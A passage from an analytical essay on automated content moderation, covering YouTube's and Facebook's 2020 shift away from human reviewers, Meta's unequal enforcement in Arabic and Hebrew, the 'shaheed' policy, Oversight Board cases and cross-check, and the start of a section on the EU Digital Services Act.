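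The first quarter of 2020 is also an awkward baseline. It includes about two weeks of the new arrangement, and since users have 30 days to appeal, some second-quarter appeals concerned first-quarter removals. YouTube also removed about two million fewer videos than normal that quarter, according to the marketing research company WARC (2020). Second-quarter removals were 87% higher than in the first quarter, but only 27% higher than in the second quarter of 2019, when YouTube removed 8,988,500 videos according to Neowin's *YouTube removed the most number of videos in a single quarter* (2020).

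The rise in the overturn rate is harder to attribute to the baseline. The figures in Engadget's *YouTube’s appeal process is largely ineffective* (2020) imply that about 22% of appeals succeeded in the last quarter of 2019, although Google later recounted both the appeals and the reinstatements for that quarter. In the spring of 2020, half of appeals succeeded.

People were also spending more time online, and if they uploaded more videos, YouTube would have removed more without any change in policy. The available totals don't separate this effect from that of removing human review. However, the new rules about the virus are unlikely to have caused most of the increase. Removals for violent extremism rose from about 260,000 to 921,000, and those for child safety and nudity roughly doubled, according to TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators*.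 Axios counted 3.8 million removals for child safety and 1.7 million for nudity in the second quarter. Together these three categories account for about 3.4 million of the 5.3 million additional removals, and none of them includes false claims about COVID-19.

### Facebook's uneven results

In March, Mark Zuckerberg told reporters that Facebook might be "a little less effective in the near term" (Michigan Public, 2020). Results varied greatly by type of content. The table shows how many pieces of content the company acted on in each of the first three quarters of 2020, using the figures first published for each quarter.

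| | January–March | April–June | July–September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-injury, Instagram | 1.3 million | 275,000 | 1.3 million |
| Child nudity and sexual exploitation, Instagram | 1.0 million | 479,400 | 1.0 million |
| Violent and graphic content, Facebook | 25.4 million | 15.1 million | 19.2 million |
| Hate speech, Facebook | 9.6 million | 22.5 million | 22.1 million |
| Hate speech, Instagram | 808,900 | 3.3 million | 6.5 million |

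On Instagram, actions against suicide and self-injury content fell by 79% in one quarter. On Facebook they fell by 46%, from 1.7 million to 911,000, according to Facebook's *Community Standards Enforcement Report August 2020* (2020). In *Community Standards Enforcement Report, August 2020*, Guy Rosen (2020), the company's vice-president of integrity, attributed the declines to the shortage of reviewers. Facebook relied heavily on reviewers to judge posts about self-harm and child exploitation. Their work also helped improve the software that finds identical and nearly identical copies of such posts, so losing reviewers could also reduce automatic removals. Rosen added that the remaining staff had concentrated on the most harmful material.

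Part of the decline came from misclassification. According to Meta's *Corrections and adjustments*, Facebook had acted on some self-harm posts under its rule against violent and graphic content, and it moved them to the right category after manual review recovered in September. The company did not correct the Instagram total until November 2021 and did not say how large the correction was, so the 79% fall is overstated by an unknown amount.

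Tubefilter contrasted YouTube's decision to remove too much with Facebook's apparent decision to remove too little. The contrast fits Facebook's record on self-harm but not on hate speech, where its removals more than doubled. Rosen attributed the increase to better detection in English and wider automation in languages such as Spanish, Arabic, Indonesian and Burmese. Facebook had started some of this work before reviewers went home, so the increase does not measure the effect of their absence.

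Rosen attributed the fall in self-harm removals to a shortage of reviewers, but it also involved a choice. Facebook could have let software remove many more suspected self-harm posts on its own, as YouTube did with suspected extremism. By relying on scarce reviewers, Facebook accepted that more violations would stay up. Douek thought removing less was hardly an alternative during the pandemic, because platforms would soon fill with spam and harmful misinformation. That is a good argument against switching the software off everywhere, but a company can still prefer missed violations in one category and wrongful removals in another, as Facebook's results suggest it did.

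It is hard to say how many violations Facebook missed, because a fall in removals could also mean that people posted less forbidden material. Prevalence, the share of views that went to violating posts, might have settled the question. But for self-harm, Facebook reported only that prevalence was below 0.05%, so exposure could have doubled from a low level without changing the published figure. For violent content and adult nudity, the company did not calculate prevalence that quarter because it prioritized removing harmful posts over measuring prevalence.

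Appeals were an even poorer guide. With fewer reviewers, Facebook could not always offer them, so it let users record disagreement with a decision. It reviewed many of these complaints and restored some posts, but did not count the complaints as appeals until the second quarter of 2022. The number of appeals fell sharply in 2020 mainly because fewer people could make one, which also makes it impossible to calculate a change in Facebook's appeal and reinstatement rates comparable with YouTube's.

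### Bringing reviewers back

By September 2020, YouTube was bringing back more human reviewers. Its chief product officer, Neal Mohan, told the *Financial Times* that the machines could not be as precise as people, according to Tubefilter (2020). YouTube removed just over 9.3 million videos in the last quarter of the year, about 18% fewer than in the spring but still well above the first quarter's total.

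On Instagram, actions against self-harm and child exploitation had returned to their earlier levels by the autumn, as the table shows. Rosen (2020) said in *Community Standards Enforcement Report, November 2020* that reviewers still concentrated on these subjects while capacity remained low. Self-harm removals also recovered partly because Facebook had widened its rule to cover more kinds of graphic self-harm content. Hate speech removals stayed high even after some reviewers returned, so automation in that area was more than a temporary replacement for them.

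Within one quarter, YouTube's managers changed what happened to millions of videos by deciding which kind of mistake they preferred, and they could change course again a few months later. They told users in advance that the software would remove more videos that broke no rules, though they did not know which ones. This is strong evidence that people can control the results of automated moderation in the aggregate. The effects of the policy were harder to reverse than the policy itself. In its August account, YouTube did not describe any general review of removals that nobody had appealed, so an uploader who did not appeal may never have got the video back.

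These error rates are a poor guide to how accurate moderation without reviewers would be today, because they came from the classifiers used in 2020 and Meta has since begun to use language models.

Brookings' *COVID-19 is triggering a massive experiment in algorithmic content moderation* warned that companies were giving some regions priority for the few reviewers they had left. The software was also less effective in less widely spoken languages, for which it had less training data. Users of those languages could therefore lose human review where the software was weakest, and a single rate for the whole platform would not show this.

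## Unequal enforcement of the same rules in Arabic and Hebrew

When fighting broke out between Israel and Hamas in May 2021, Meta's rules were the same for posts in Arabic and Hebrew. According to an independent review that Meta commissioned, the company wrongly removed more posts per user in Arabic and missed more violations in Hebrew. The wording of one rule caused part of this disparity. The rest came from choices that users could not see, such as which languages had a classifier and how Meta assigned posts to reviewers.

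The Oversight Board had asked for the review in September 2021. It wanted someone with ties to neither side of the Israeli-Palestinian conflict to determine whether Facebook moderated Arabic and Hebrew content without bias, including when software made the decisions. Meta hired BSR, a sustainable business consultancy. *Human Rights Due Diligence of Meta’s Impacts in Israel and Palestine* (Allison-Hope, Vaughan and Andersen, 2022) presented the results.

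### Errors in both directions

BSR interviewed Meta's staff and people affected by its decisions, analysed the company's enforcement data, and examined individual removals and account restrictions. Its review gives the direction of the errors but not their size. BSR could not work out how many posts Meta should have removed, because prevalence data existed only for whole markets, such as the Arabic one, and not for Israel or the Palestinian territories. It also judged the internal data too weak to publish in detail.

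BSR found that Meta wrongly removed more content in Arabic than in Hebrew, even after adjusting for the number of speakers of each language. Meta's software also flagged possible violations at a much higher rate in Arabic. The evidence that Meta missed more violations in Hebrew is weaker, because the company had no measure of missed violations and BSR relied on documents and interviews. Meta also made the opposite errors, leaving up some Arabic posts that praised Hamas or incited violence against Israelis and wrongly removing posts from some Israeli accounts.

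BSR had no data on whether violations were more common in one language than the other. A higher rate of violations would explain more removals, but not by itself more wrongful removals. It could contribute to wrongful removals indirectly, because people who live under a government run by Hamas probably also write more innocent posts that look like forbidden praise.

### Below the text of the rules

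Meta had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but none in Hebrew, so its staff had no threshold to set for Hebrew. The company had also lost Hebrew-speaking employees and contractors in the weeks before the fighting. On peak days its caseload rose as much as tenfold, and it had too few reviewers in both languages.

BSR thought the Arabic classifier was probably less accurate for Palestinian Arabic than for more common dialects, and that Meta might have sent posts to reviewers who did not understand the dialect. These two problems would reinforce each other, because the classifier learns from reviewers' decisions, including their mistakes. Hebrew is more standardized and most of its speakers live in Israel, so a Hebrew reviewer was likely to understand both the language and the context.

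BSR put these forward as causes for Meta to investigate, but leaked company documents had already suggested similar causes. MPR News' *Facebook's language gaps weaken screening of hate, terrorism* (2021) reported that both the software and the reviewers struggled with spoken Arabic dialects, even though Arabic was Facebook's third most common language.

An outsourced worker for Meta, rather than a classifier, made the most conspicuous error. While copying terms from an updated US Treasury list that included the Al Aqsa Brigade, the worker added #AlAqsa to a list of blocked hashtags. Meta's software then hid the hashtag from search results. People were using it to post about the Al-Aqsa Mosque, one of the holiest sites in Islam, which Israeli police had entered during prayers on 7 May. Users reported the block on 11 May, and Meta explained it the next day.

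The software had applied the list correctly. The people who wrote the rule on dangerous organisations had never decided to hide the name of a mosque, but a contractor at their company could do it without anyone's approval. Direction through policy covers only what the people in charge check, and they had not checked this list, which had the force of policy.

Wrongful removals also left strikes on users' accounts, which could reduce how many people saw their later posts. Users who never appealed still had these strikes when BSR finished its review. Violations of the rule on dangerous organisations carried particularly heavy penalties, which Palestinians were more likely to face.

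### Intended and unintended bias

BSR found several instances of unintentional bias at Meta against Palestinian and Arabic-speaking users. It used that term for neutral-looking policies that affect some people differently, as distinct from intentional bias, in which a company deliberately treats some people differently. It found no intentional bias at Meta and no sign of racial, ethnic or religious hostility in the teams that governed content.

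Some of this bias came from the rule on dangerous organisations itself. Meta bases its list of forbidden groups partly on US terrorism designations, which focus disproportionately on Muslim individuals and organisations. Hamas was on the list and also governed Gaza, and the rule made no exception for praising a listed group's work as a government. A Palestinian who praised a local authority could therefore break the rule, while an Israeli who did the same would not. Better classifiers would not have removed this difference and might have enforced the rule more thoroughly.

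Rights groups disputed BSR's conclusion about intent. Their joint statement, published by Human Rights Watch (2022), welcomed the review but described Meta's censorship of Palestinians as "constant and deliberate". BSR's evidence supports a narrower conclusion, that the people and records it examined showed no hostile motive. Motive also matters less once a company knows about a disparity, and after the review Meta knew about the Hebrew gap, even if it had not intended it in 2021.

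### Repairs, and a new threshold

Meta made some of the repairs before BSR's findings appeared. According to its response to the review, it had launched a Hebrew classifier and begun requiring an internal team to approve any blocklist term that a contractor proposed (Meta, 2022). A year later, Meta (2023) marked the classifier as complete and said it knew of no comparable blocklist error since the change.

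Meta took longer to start sending Arabic posts to reviewers who understood the dialect. It studied two years of data, concluded that this routing would make moderation of the most serious content more precise, and said that doing so would require a fundamental change to its systems. Meta (2025) reported that it launched the new routing in November 2024, more than two years after BSR recommended it. Meta (2024) reported that in the meantime it had improved the routing of Arabic content and added Hebrew moderation resources in response to the war that began on 7 October 2023.

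That war had tested the earlier repairs within weeks. The *Wall Street Journal*'s *Inside Meta, Debate Over What’s Fair in Suppressing Comments* (2023) reported that the company's tools still struggled with Palestinian Arabic and that some lacked enough Hebrew data to work effectively. Meta had evidently not solved the problem, despite having a "complete" classifier.

The *Journal* also reported that hateful comments surged on Instagram after the Hamas attack. Managers tightened the automatic filters across the region, then tightened them again only in the Palestinian territories. Ynetnews' *Meta struggles to police rules amid Israel-Gaza war* gives the thresholds from that report. Meta first lowered the score at which it acted from 80% to 40%, which had the desired effect in Israel, Lebanon, Syria and Egypt. It then lowered the score to 25% for Palestinians. A spokesperson said Meta needed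 the lower threshold to match its results elsewhere because more comments from Palestinians broke the rules.

This change to comments was separate from the lower thresholds for automatic removal that Meta confirmed to the Oversight Board.

If the scores were accurate probabilities, a comment that scored exactly 80% would have a one in five chance of being innocent. Meta would hide three innocent comments for every two violations among those that scored exactly 40%, and three for every one among those that scored 25%. If the classifier was less accurate in Palestinian Arabic, as BSR suspected, the share of innocent comments may have been even higher.

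Meta accepted weaker evidence against a comment from a Palestinian than against one from an Israeli because it was trying to make the amount of hateful material left visible in each place more equal. When violations are more common in one group, a platform often cannot equalize both what it misses and how readily it acts against innocent people. There is a case for Meta's choice during a wave of incitement, since the material left up may target people in the same region. But the company had publicly promised to apply its policies equally around the world, and Muslim employees objected internally that its actions contradicted its words.

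The change is also hard to classify under BSR's distinction between intentional and unintentional bias. Managers deliberately treated one territory differently, which fits BSR's definition of intentional bias, but their stated purpose was to limit hateful comments, not to harm Palestinians. Even without a hostile motive, people who set policy can knowingly choose who will bear most of the additional errors.

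Meta softened the consequences of some wartime mistakes. According to the Oversight Board's *Al-Shifa Hospital* decision, Meta withheld strikes when software removed a video for matching one that specialists had already judged to break the rules. This addressed part of the problem with false strikes that BSR had found in 2021. Campaigners nevertheless thought the overall pattern continued. In October 2024, a joint letter in ARTICLE 19's *Israel and Palestine* (2024) accused Meta of doing too little about BSR's findings. SMEX, a digital-rights group, wrote that throughout 2024 Meta kept removing too much content from Palestinians and too little incitement in Hebrew. Such groups hear from the people affected, so their accounts are better evidence that errors continued than of how common they were.

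### A single word

"Shaheed" is an Arabic honorific that English speakers usually translate as "martyr". Arabic speakers also use it for people who die in accidents, disasters or attacks, and some families use it as a name. When a post used the word to describe someone on Meta's list of dangerous individuals, Meta treated it as praise and removed the post, even in news reports, neutral discussion or condemnation. Meta thought the word probably led to more removals than any other word or phrase on its platforms.

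Meta began to reconsider this policy in 2020, could not agree on a replacement, and asked the Oversight Board for advice in February 2023. The Board's *Referring to Designated Dangerous Individuals as “Shaheed”* (2024) called the ban disproportionate. It gives the example of a resident's complaint about the state of a local road, which Meta would remove if the road was named after a listed person and the name included "shaheed". In every language, Meta's public rules had given the same example of forbidden praise, a phrase calling a convicted terrorist a martyr. The Arabic version translated "martyr" as "shaheed".

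A reviewer who removed the complaint about the road would have followed the rule, and a perfectly accurate classifier would remove every similar post. Because these removals would count as correct, breaking down error rates by language would not reveal the harm, which comes from the rule itself. The Board thought the ban also encouraged ordinary errors, because reviewers and software that treated the word as suspicious would remove posts about people who were not on the list.

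After October 2023, the Board commissioned a study of more than 12,000 public posts that used the word. Only two supported Hamas, and nearly all the others described Palestinian casualties without mentioning any listed person or group. But the researchers could see only posts Meta had left up, so the sample excluded many of the posts most likely to contain praise.

A minority of the Board wanted to keep the ban or adopt a more cautious compromise. Some pointed out that terrorist organisations use the word to glorify killers, which can help them recruit. Others thought that without good data on the harm or the wrongful removals, Meta should err on the side of safety. The majority recommended removing such posts only if they broke another rule or contained one of three signals of violence: a picture of a weapon, a statement of intent to carry or use one, or a reference to an attack on Meta's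 list. Even then, posts that reported on, condemned or neutrally discussed the person should stay up.

Meta's *PAO on the treatment of the term “shaheed” (شهيد)* (2024) reports that Meta tested the proposal on a sample of real posts, found that the three signals caught the most potentially harmful content, and accepted the proposal in July 2024. The Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) compared 31,498 posts from the months before and after the change. The number of posts a day that contained "shaheed" and had more than 50,000 views rose by 19.5%. The comparison had no control group, so some of that increase may be due to events in the war. It also left out less popular posts, which are the kind most users write.

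### Error rates by language

Suppose a platform removes a million posts in one language, 5% of them wrongly, and 20,000 in another, 40% of them wrongly. Its overall rate of wrongful removal is 5.7%. Reducing the second language's rate to 5% would cut wrongful removals in that language from 8,000 to 1,000, but would lower the overall rate by only 0.7 percentage points. A manager who looked only at the overall rate would have little reason to pay for the work.

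Opposite errors can also cancel out in a platform's total number of removals. If it wrongly removes 1,000 posts in Arabic and wrongly leaves up 1,000 in Hebrew, the total is the same as if it had made neither error.

The people who set policy therefore need both kinds of error broken down by group. During the "shaheed" inquiry, Meta told the Board that it tested accuracy across the whole policy on dangerous organisations. The Board objected that a system could do well on average and still do badly on posts containing "shaheed". Meta has since begun to measure different types of violation within the policy. But it declined the Board's request to publish classifier results that outsiders could compare across languages or regions, citing limitations it did not specify.

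Meta also declined to measure which groups suffer from the violations it misses. BSR found that the company could not tell whether antisemitic posts increased in May 2021 because it did not record the targets of hate speech. In its final update, Meta counted 16 of BSR's 21 recommendations as fully implemented, but said it would take no further action on tracking attacks against particular groups because it had other priorities.

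Independent research from 2025 and 2026 suggests that differences between languages persist. *Think Outside the Data* (2025), based on interviews with 22 specialists in Tamil, Swahili, Maghrebi Arabic and Quechua, reports that moderation errors in these languages are typically high. Interviews cannot establish an error rate, but tests of models also show differences between languages. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) describes AfriHate, a collection of hateful and abusive posts in fifteen African languages, labelled by native speakers. The AfriHate researchers found that models' performance depended heavily on the language. They also noted that platforms sometimes failed to moderate at all and sometimes removed innocent posts because of a keyword, a combination similar to the one BSR found in Hebrew and Arabic.

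Even a separate figure for Arabic would average across its dialects. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) tested models on sexist posts in several Arabic dialects and found that pooled scores hid differences between them. Models with similar overall scores could also make opposite mistakes. GPT-5.6 Terra, a general-purpose language model, could flag religious discussions of modesty that the human labellers did not consider sexist, while smaller models trained for the task could miss sexism phrased as advice or praise. Adapting a model to Moroccan Arabic gave it no clear advantage on Moroccan posts, so a classifier for each dialect may not be enough.

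These studies did not measure Meta's enforcement, so they can't show whether its gap between Arabic and Hebrew has closed. Meta said in 2026 that its newer AI systems cover more languages, but a system can cover a language and still make more mistakes in it than in others. Meta already has software that detects Arabic dialects, so it could estimate precision separately for each dialect if the people who label the posts understand that dialect.

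## The Oversight Board: using single cases to change a system

The Oversight Board hears appeals about single posts on Facebook, Instagram and Threads, and uses the few cases it picks to recommend changes to how Meta moderates everything else. It rules on posts much as a court would, and Douek thought courts were a poor model for moderation. But many of the Board's recommendations concern Meta's choices about classifiers, banks of known images and penalties, which she wanted outsiders to examine.

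### Appointments, money and powers

Facebook, as Meta was then called, set up the Board in 2020. The company chose the first co-chairs, then worked with them to choose the other founding members. Since then, the Board's members have picked new candidates, and the trustees of a separate trust have formally appointed them.

Meta pays for the Board through that trust. It contributed $130 million in 2019 and later promised another $150 million, according to the Oversight Board. The payments are irrevocable, so Meta cannot punish an unwelcome ruling by taking its money back, but it can decline to pay more. Meta reduced the Board's funding early in 2026 and reportedly planned further cuts for 2027 and 2028, according to *Meta gives Oversight Board $13 million to keep it afloat through 2028* (2026). Reuters reported in May that Meta had given the Board $13 million, which should keep it running through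 2028.

Users can appeal to the Board once they have exhausted Meta's own appeals. In 2024 the Board received 558,235 appeals and issued 65 decisions, about one for every 8,600 appeals, according to its annual report. It gives priority to cases that could affect many users, matter greatly to public debate or raise important questions about Meta's policies, as it explained in *Meta's Approach To Disabling Accounts To Be Examined in Authoritarian Profile Case* (2026). Meta can also refer cases to the Board, and did so eight times in 2024.

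Meta must carry out the Board's ruling on a post. Under the Board's charter, Meta also treats identical posts in the same context the same way where that is feasible. The Board's recommendations and its advisory opinions on whole policies, such as the one on "shaheed", do not bind Meta, though it must answer the recommendations publicly within 60 days. A ruling therefore decides what happens to one post and perhaps its copies, but any change to a threshold, a classifier or a quality check needs Meta's consent.

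### A post about breast cancer

In October 2020 an Instagram user in Brazil posted a pink picture made up of eight photographs of breast cancer symptoms, five of which showed uncovered nipples. Instagram's rules allowed such nudity to raise awareness of breast cancer, and the words "breast cancer" appeared in Portuguese at the top, but a nudity classifier removed the post. After the Board took up the case, Facebook restored the post and argued that there was nothing left to decide. The Board went ahead and overturned the removal, but because the post was already back up, only the Board's recommendations could make any practical difference.

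In one recommendation, the Board asked Facebook to get better at detecting text in images, so that its software would stop flagging posts like this one. Facebook agreed and changed the software in July 2021. During 30 days in early 2023, the change sent human reviewers 2,500 pieces of content that the software would previously have removed, according to the Oversight Board's *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation*. A new classifier for health content sent them about 1,000 more in a 30-day period. If those periods were typical, a case about one picture has prevented the automatic removal of more than 40,000 posts a year, though reviewers may still have removed some of them.

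It is impossible to tell how much of the problem this solved. *Burden of Proof*, an account by Shiffman, Miller and colleagues of the Board's attempts to check Meta's work, reports that the Board asked how many posts about breast cancer Meta removed in total. The Board offered to accept a figure for Brazil alone or for posts in Portuguese, but Meta provided neither. The repair dealt with most of the wrongly removed posts if the old software removed 5,000 a month, but with 3.5% at best if it removed 100,000.

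The Board's other recommendation on automation went much further, asking Meta to keep checking a representative sample of all its automated removals, reverse the mistakes it found and learn from them. Such an audit would have shown what share of Meta's automated removals were wrong, a figure nobody could work out for YouTube from its appeals in 2020. Meta's current method of estimating precision covers only the measurement part of the recommendation.

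### One cartoon in a bank

A reviewer who misjudges a post normally causes one wrongful removal. At Meta, a reviewer can also add an image to a Media Matching Service bank, a collection of known content, and the software then treats every copy the same way. Facebook repeatedly removed a cartoon about police violence in Colombia because a reviewer had wrongly added it to a bank of forbidden content.

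In its 2022 decision, the Board found that 215 people had appealed against the removals and 98% of them had succeeded. Meta's reviewers had therefore decided about 210 times that the cartoon broke no rule. Each time, they restored one post but left the cartoon in the bank, so automated removals of other posts continued. Meta took the cartoon out of the bank only when the case reached the Board. This closely matches Douek's fourth premise, that correcting a single mistake leaves its cause in place.

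Yet the episode also shows a weakness in the audits she preferred. YouTube uploaders disputed just under 3% of removals in 2020. If Facebook's users appealed at the same rate, the one bank entry would have taken down more than 7,000 posts. An auditor who drew 10,000 posts at random from 70 million removals could expect to find the cartoon about once, and would record it as one error among many. Meta could have found the entry far more easily by grouping successful appeals by the bank entry that caused the removal. The Board therefore recommended that Meta reconsider an entry when appeals against its removals succeed at a high rate. It also asked the company to publish how often its banks contained mistakes.

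An image missing from a bank can also do harm. In 2024 the Board considered two AI-made nude images, one resembling an American public figure and the other an Indian one. Meta had already added the first to a bank but added the second only after the Board asked about it. Meta said it had relied on news reports to identify the American image and had found none about the Indian one. The Board pointed out that this method would fail almost everyone who is not famous. If the Board had not asked about a single image, outsiders would probably not have learned that Meta was using press coverage to decide which images went into the bank.

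### Cross-check

Whereas the bank repeated the same error for thousands of users, cross-check treated users differently under the same rule. When Meta's software or reviewers found that an ordinary user's post broke a rule, the company generally removed it. If the user was on a cross-check list, which included politicians, celebrities, news organisations and Meta's business partners, the post stayed up until additional reviewers had considered it.

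Press reporting, along with the Board's cases, brought this system to light. The Board first asked about cross-check when it reviewed Donald Trump's suspension in 2021. Facebook replied that the system applied to a small number of decisions. According to internal documents that the *Wall Street Journal* published that September, the lists had covered 5.8 million users in 2020. Facebook admitted that its answer had been misleading and asked the Board for an advisory opinion.

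In that December 2022 opinion, the Board reported that Meta took more than five days on average to decide on a listed user's post. By then, most posts have reached most of the people who will ever see them. In 2019, a football star posted intimate images of a woman without her consent, and they stayed up for more than a day. Meta would normally have disabled the account, but it only removed the post. Meta described cross-check as a protection against mistakes, yet it had not tracked whether the extra review made decisions more accurate. The Board concluded that the programme seemed designed more to satisfy business concerns than to protect human rights.

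A policy includes the evidence a company requires before it acts and the time it allows a post to stay up in the meantime. Meta varied these between users, even though the same written policy applied to everyone. Listed users had a higher threshold for removal and an extra check that other people could not request. During the war in Gaza, Meta hid Palestinians' comments on weaker evidence than usual. Readers of the Community Standards could not have discovered either difference.

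Some version of cross-check is defensible. Wrongly removing a newspaper's report affects many more people than wrongly removing a private joke, so it makes sense to check the removal more carefully. But a threat or an intimate image also does more harm when millions of people see it. Leaving the post visible during the extra check is harder to defend than the check itself, and the Board recommended that Meta hide the most harmful posts in the meantime. It also wanted Meta to treat users whose speech matters to the public separately from those who matter to its business.

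In March 2023 Meta agreed to modify the programme and report on it regularly, as Roth wrote in The Verge. It accepted most of the Board's 32 recommendations at least in part. However, it refused to mark publicly which politicians, businesses and media accounts were on the lists for a second look.

### From commitment to effect

Meta says it has committed to implementing, or exploring the feasibility of implementing, 80% (about 260) of the 326 recommendations it had answered by the end of 2025. It may later reject the recommendations it has promised only to study.

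The Board keeps a separate count and treats a recommendation as implemented only if Meta has published information that proves it. The table gives the Board's results as of 18 August 2025.

| Status | Recommendations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Full implementation, with published proof | 60 | 19% |
| Partial implementation, with published proof | 47 | 15% |
| Meta reports progress | 89 | 28% |
| Meta says it has done this or already did it, without published proof | 47 | 15% |
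| Meta declined, omitted or reframed it | 72 | 23% |

By this count, the Board could verify that Meta had implemented about a third of its recommendations at least in part, and fewer than a fifth in full. The trend since 2023 is less encouraging than the annual report's language suggests. At the end of 2023, Shiffman and colleagues put the share of closed recommendations with proven full implementation at 26%, counting as closed those on which Meta had finished work or refused to act. The 2025 figures imply 27%. The share with proven partial implementation rose more, from 15% to about 21%.

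Meta can mark a Board recommendation "complete" after implementing only part of it. The Board had asked the company to make sure that its Content Library, a research tool, adequately replaced an older tool, CrowdTangle. The Board would consider this done when at least 75% of a representative sample of researchers said they could reasonably continue their work. In its appendix for the second half of 2025, Meta listed improvements to the Content Library, reported no such survey and marked the recommendation complete. The company accurately described this as partial implementation, but someone who only counted completed recommendations would not know that.

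Meta sometimes answers a different question from the one the Board asked. In 2021 its software flagged a post of Indigenous art about the unmarked graves of children at a Canadian residential school, and a reviewer agreed that it was hate speech. The Board asked Meta to measure how accurately it applied the exceptions that should have protected such posts. Thirteen months later, Meta replied that its precision for hate speech as a whole was "consistently very high". That average could be correct even if Meta removed every post of this kind, because there are so few of them. Meta explained that it had no ready sample of such posts and that experts would have to label one by hand. That would have taken considerable work, but without it nobody could know whether the case had helped the people it concerned.

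Evidence that Meta added a feature is not enough to show that moderation improved. After a case about a satirical meme, Meta let people explain in an appeal that their post was a joke or was meant to raise awareness. In February 2024 it received more than seven million appeals over hate speech removals, and eight in ten of those users chose to add such context. These figures show that people wanted the option, but finding out whether reviewers paid attention to the explanations would require comparing the accuracy of appeal decisions with and without them.

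The best evidence that the Board has had a large effect concerns penalties. At its suggestion, Meta began letting users avoid a strike for a first, less serious violation by completing a short lesson on the rule. In the three months from January 2025, nearly three million people started the lesson and at least 80% finished it. Well over two million people therefore avoided a strike that could have counted toward later restrictions. These figures don't measure whether they went on to break fewer rules.

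Almost all these numbers come from Meta. According to its list of twelve completed impact assessments, last updated in October 2025, most rely on its internal data. The Board has run a few checks of its own. In 2023 it told Meta to permit an Iranian protest slogan that translates literally as "death to Khamenei" but can also mean "down with Khamenei". Meta said it had complied but supplied no evidence, so the Board's staff used CrowdTangle to count public posts before and after the decision. They found nearly 30% more on Instagram and no significant change on Facebook. An increase in protests could also have produced more posts, so this is only moderate evidence that the recommendation worked. The Board's analysts are independent of Meta's staff, but they work for an organisation that Meta funds and that wants to show results. A full outside assessment would need Meta's data and an assessor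 with no stake in the result.

### Whether picked cases can diagnose a system

The Board's defenders can point to BSR's review of Arabic and Hebrew moderation, which the Board recommended after a case about an Al Jazeera post that a Facebook user had shared. That one appeal led to the sort of examination Douek wanted.

A case gives the Board a reason to ask Meta how something happened. Meta's answers can reveal a fault in its system, such as a bank entry that nobody reviews or a classifier that ignores the words in a picture, but like appeals in general, they cannot establish how common the fault is. The Board picks cases because they are unusual or important, so even if it overturned every decision it reviewed, Meta's overall error rate could be low.

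The mix of cases that reach the Board also limits which mechanisms it will find. A third of the appeals in 2024 came from the United States and Canada, compared with 7% from Central and South Asia and 3% from sub-Saharan Africa. Those shares probably reflect who knows of the Board and expects a fair hearing more than where Meta makes its mistakes. Nobody appealed over cross-check's main effect, because users did not know that others were getting an extra review. That difference in treatment, the largest the Board has examined, became public because an employee leaked documents.

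The charge of distraction also has some force. Meta can fix the visible fault and leave the general one, and may find it easier to report 2,500 rescued breast cancer posts than an error rate for all automated removals. Sixty-five decisions a year also take time that members and staff might otherwise spend analysing data. But the Board cannot compel Meta to supply such data regularly. It once asked Meta for the test results and action thresholds of individual classifiers, which would have let it calculate how many more mistakes a lower threshold would cause. If Meta provided those routinely, the Board could choose cases to explain patterns in the data instead of hoping that a case would reveal one.

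The Board sometimes acts without waiting for an appeal. It has criticised Meta's looser enforcement since January 2025, and in October 2026 its co-chairs issued a statement, outside any case, on Meta's handling of an Instagram account called "No Kings". IANS's *Oversight Board criticises Meta over election-related moderation errors* (2026) reports that they asked for more transparent and consistent enforcement around elections, after failures involving political accounts in the United States and Brazil. Such statements let the Board address a pattern sooner, but like its recommendations, they are not binding on Meta.

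### The first account case

For its first five years, the Board could review the removal of a post but not the closing of an account, although losing an account can harm a user far more. Its charter still bars users from appealing account closures to the Board. The Board took its first account case in January 2026 because Meta referred it.

An Instagram account with more than 70,000 followers published two posts showing a female journalist's face with a bullseye over it and a third calling her a "whore". According to the Oversight Board's *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026), Meta reviewed these posts together only because the journalist knew people who worked there and complained to them. The company removed the insult after her first complaint and found the threats after her second. It then closed the account permanently, though the account was slightly short of the number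 of strikes that would have closed it automatically. Specialists settled this case by considering one user's conduct, which is decision-level direction.

In June the Board upheld the ban but criticized Meta's wider system of penalties. Meta's public pages contradicted each other, with one listing a 30-day restriction after five strikes and another listing it after ten. Meta's escalating suspensions on Facebook did not apply on Instagram, where the company only stopped offenders from broadcasting live. It had done this to the account ten times. The penalty did little to prevent the user's threats, because he made them in ordinary posts and Instagram users need more than 1,000 followers to broadcast live. Meta had no penalty between blocking live broadcasts and permanently closing an account, and the Board suggested that it suspend the ability to post for a fixed time.

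More than 750 people and organisations sent comments, and most described a different problem. Many said that Meta had closed their accounts for posting child sexual exploitation material when they had posted no such material. Some had appealed and been rejected within moments, apparently without human review. The Board replied that an appeal is not effective if the company repeats the same automated process. It called for written explanations from users, human review in borderline cases, and published figures on closures by rule, region and language.

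These are sensible demands, but the case was poorly suited to investigating the complaints. Meta had chosen an account whose owner had plainly threatened someone, and its own experts had made the decision. A ruling that they were right does not show how often software closes innocent people's accounts. To learn that, the Board could have asked for a random sample of closures under the child exploitation rule and had specialists check them under suitable legal safeguards. Because this was a pilot, the Board issued principles for the whole industry rather than formal recommendations, so Meta did not have to reply within 60 days.

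The Board announced a second account case on 2 December 2026. Meta had closed an Instagram account whose profile picture showed leaders of the Iron Guard, a Romanian fascist movement, and whose name contained a racial slur. Meta again referred the case, and a human reviewer had again decided that the account broke the rules, this time after two users reported it. The owner never appealed. The Board has asked for comments on how Meta should treat violations in names and profile pictures, and unlike in the first case, it can attach formal recommendations to its decision. It has not yet reviewed a case in which software closed an account and the owner says the software was wrong.

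## Appeals and public records under the EU's Digital Services Act

The European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022) gives users the right to receive an explanation of a platform's decision, complain to the platform and get a ruling from an outside body. They can therefore challenge a decision even if the Oversight Board does not pick their case. The Act also requires platforms to publish records of their decisions in bulk. It thus provides both the individual appeals that Douek distrusted and some of the aggregate data that she wanted instead.

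### From a single notice to a public database

Article 17 requires a platform to send the user a statement of reasons when it restricts their content or account because it considers the content illegal or against its own rules. This applies to removing a post, demoting it, cutting off the user's income from it, and closing the account. The statement must describe the restriction and the facts behind it, disclose any use of automation, name the law or rule, explain why the content breaks it, and tell the user how to object. Platforms don't have to send a statement for "deceptive high-volume commercial content", commonly called spam.

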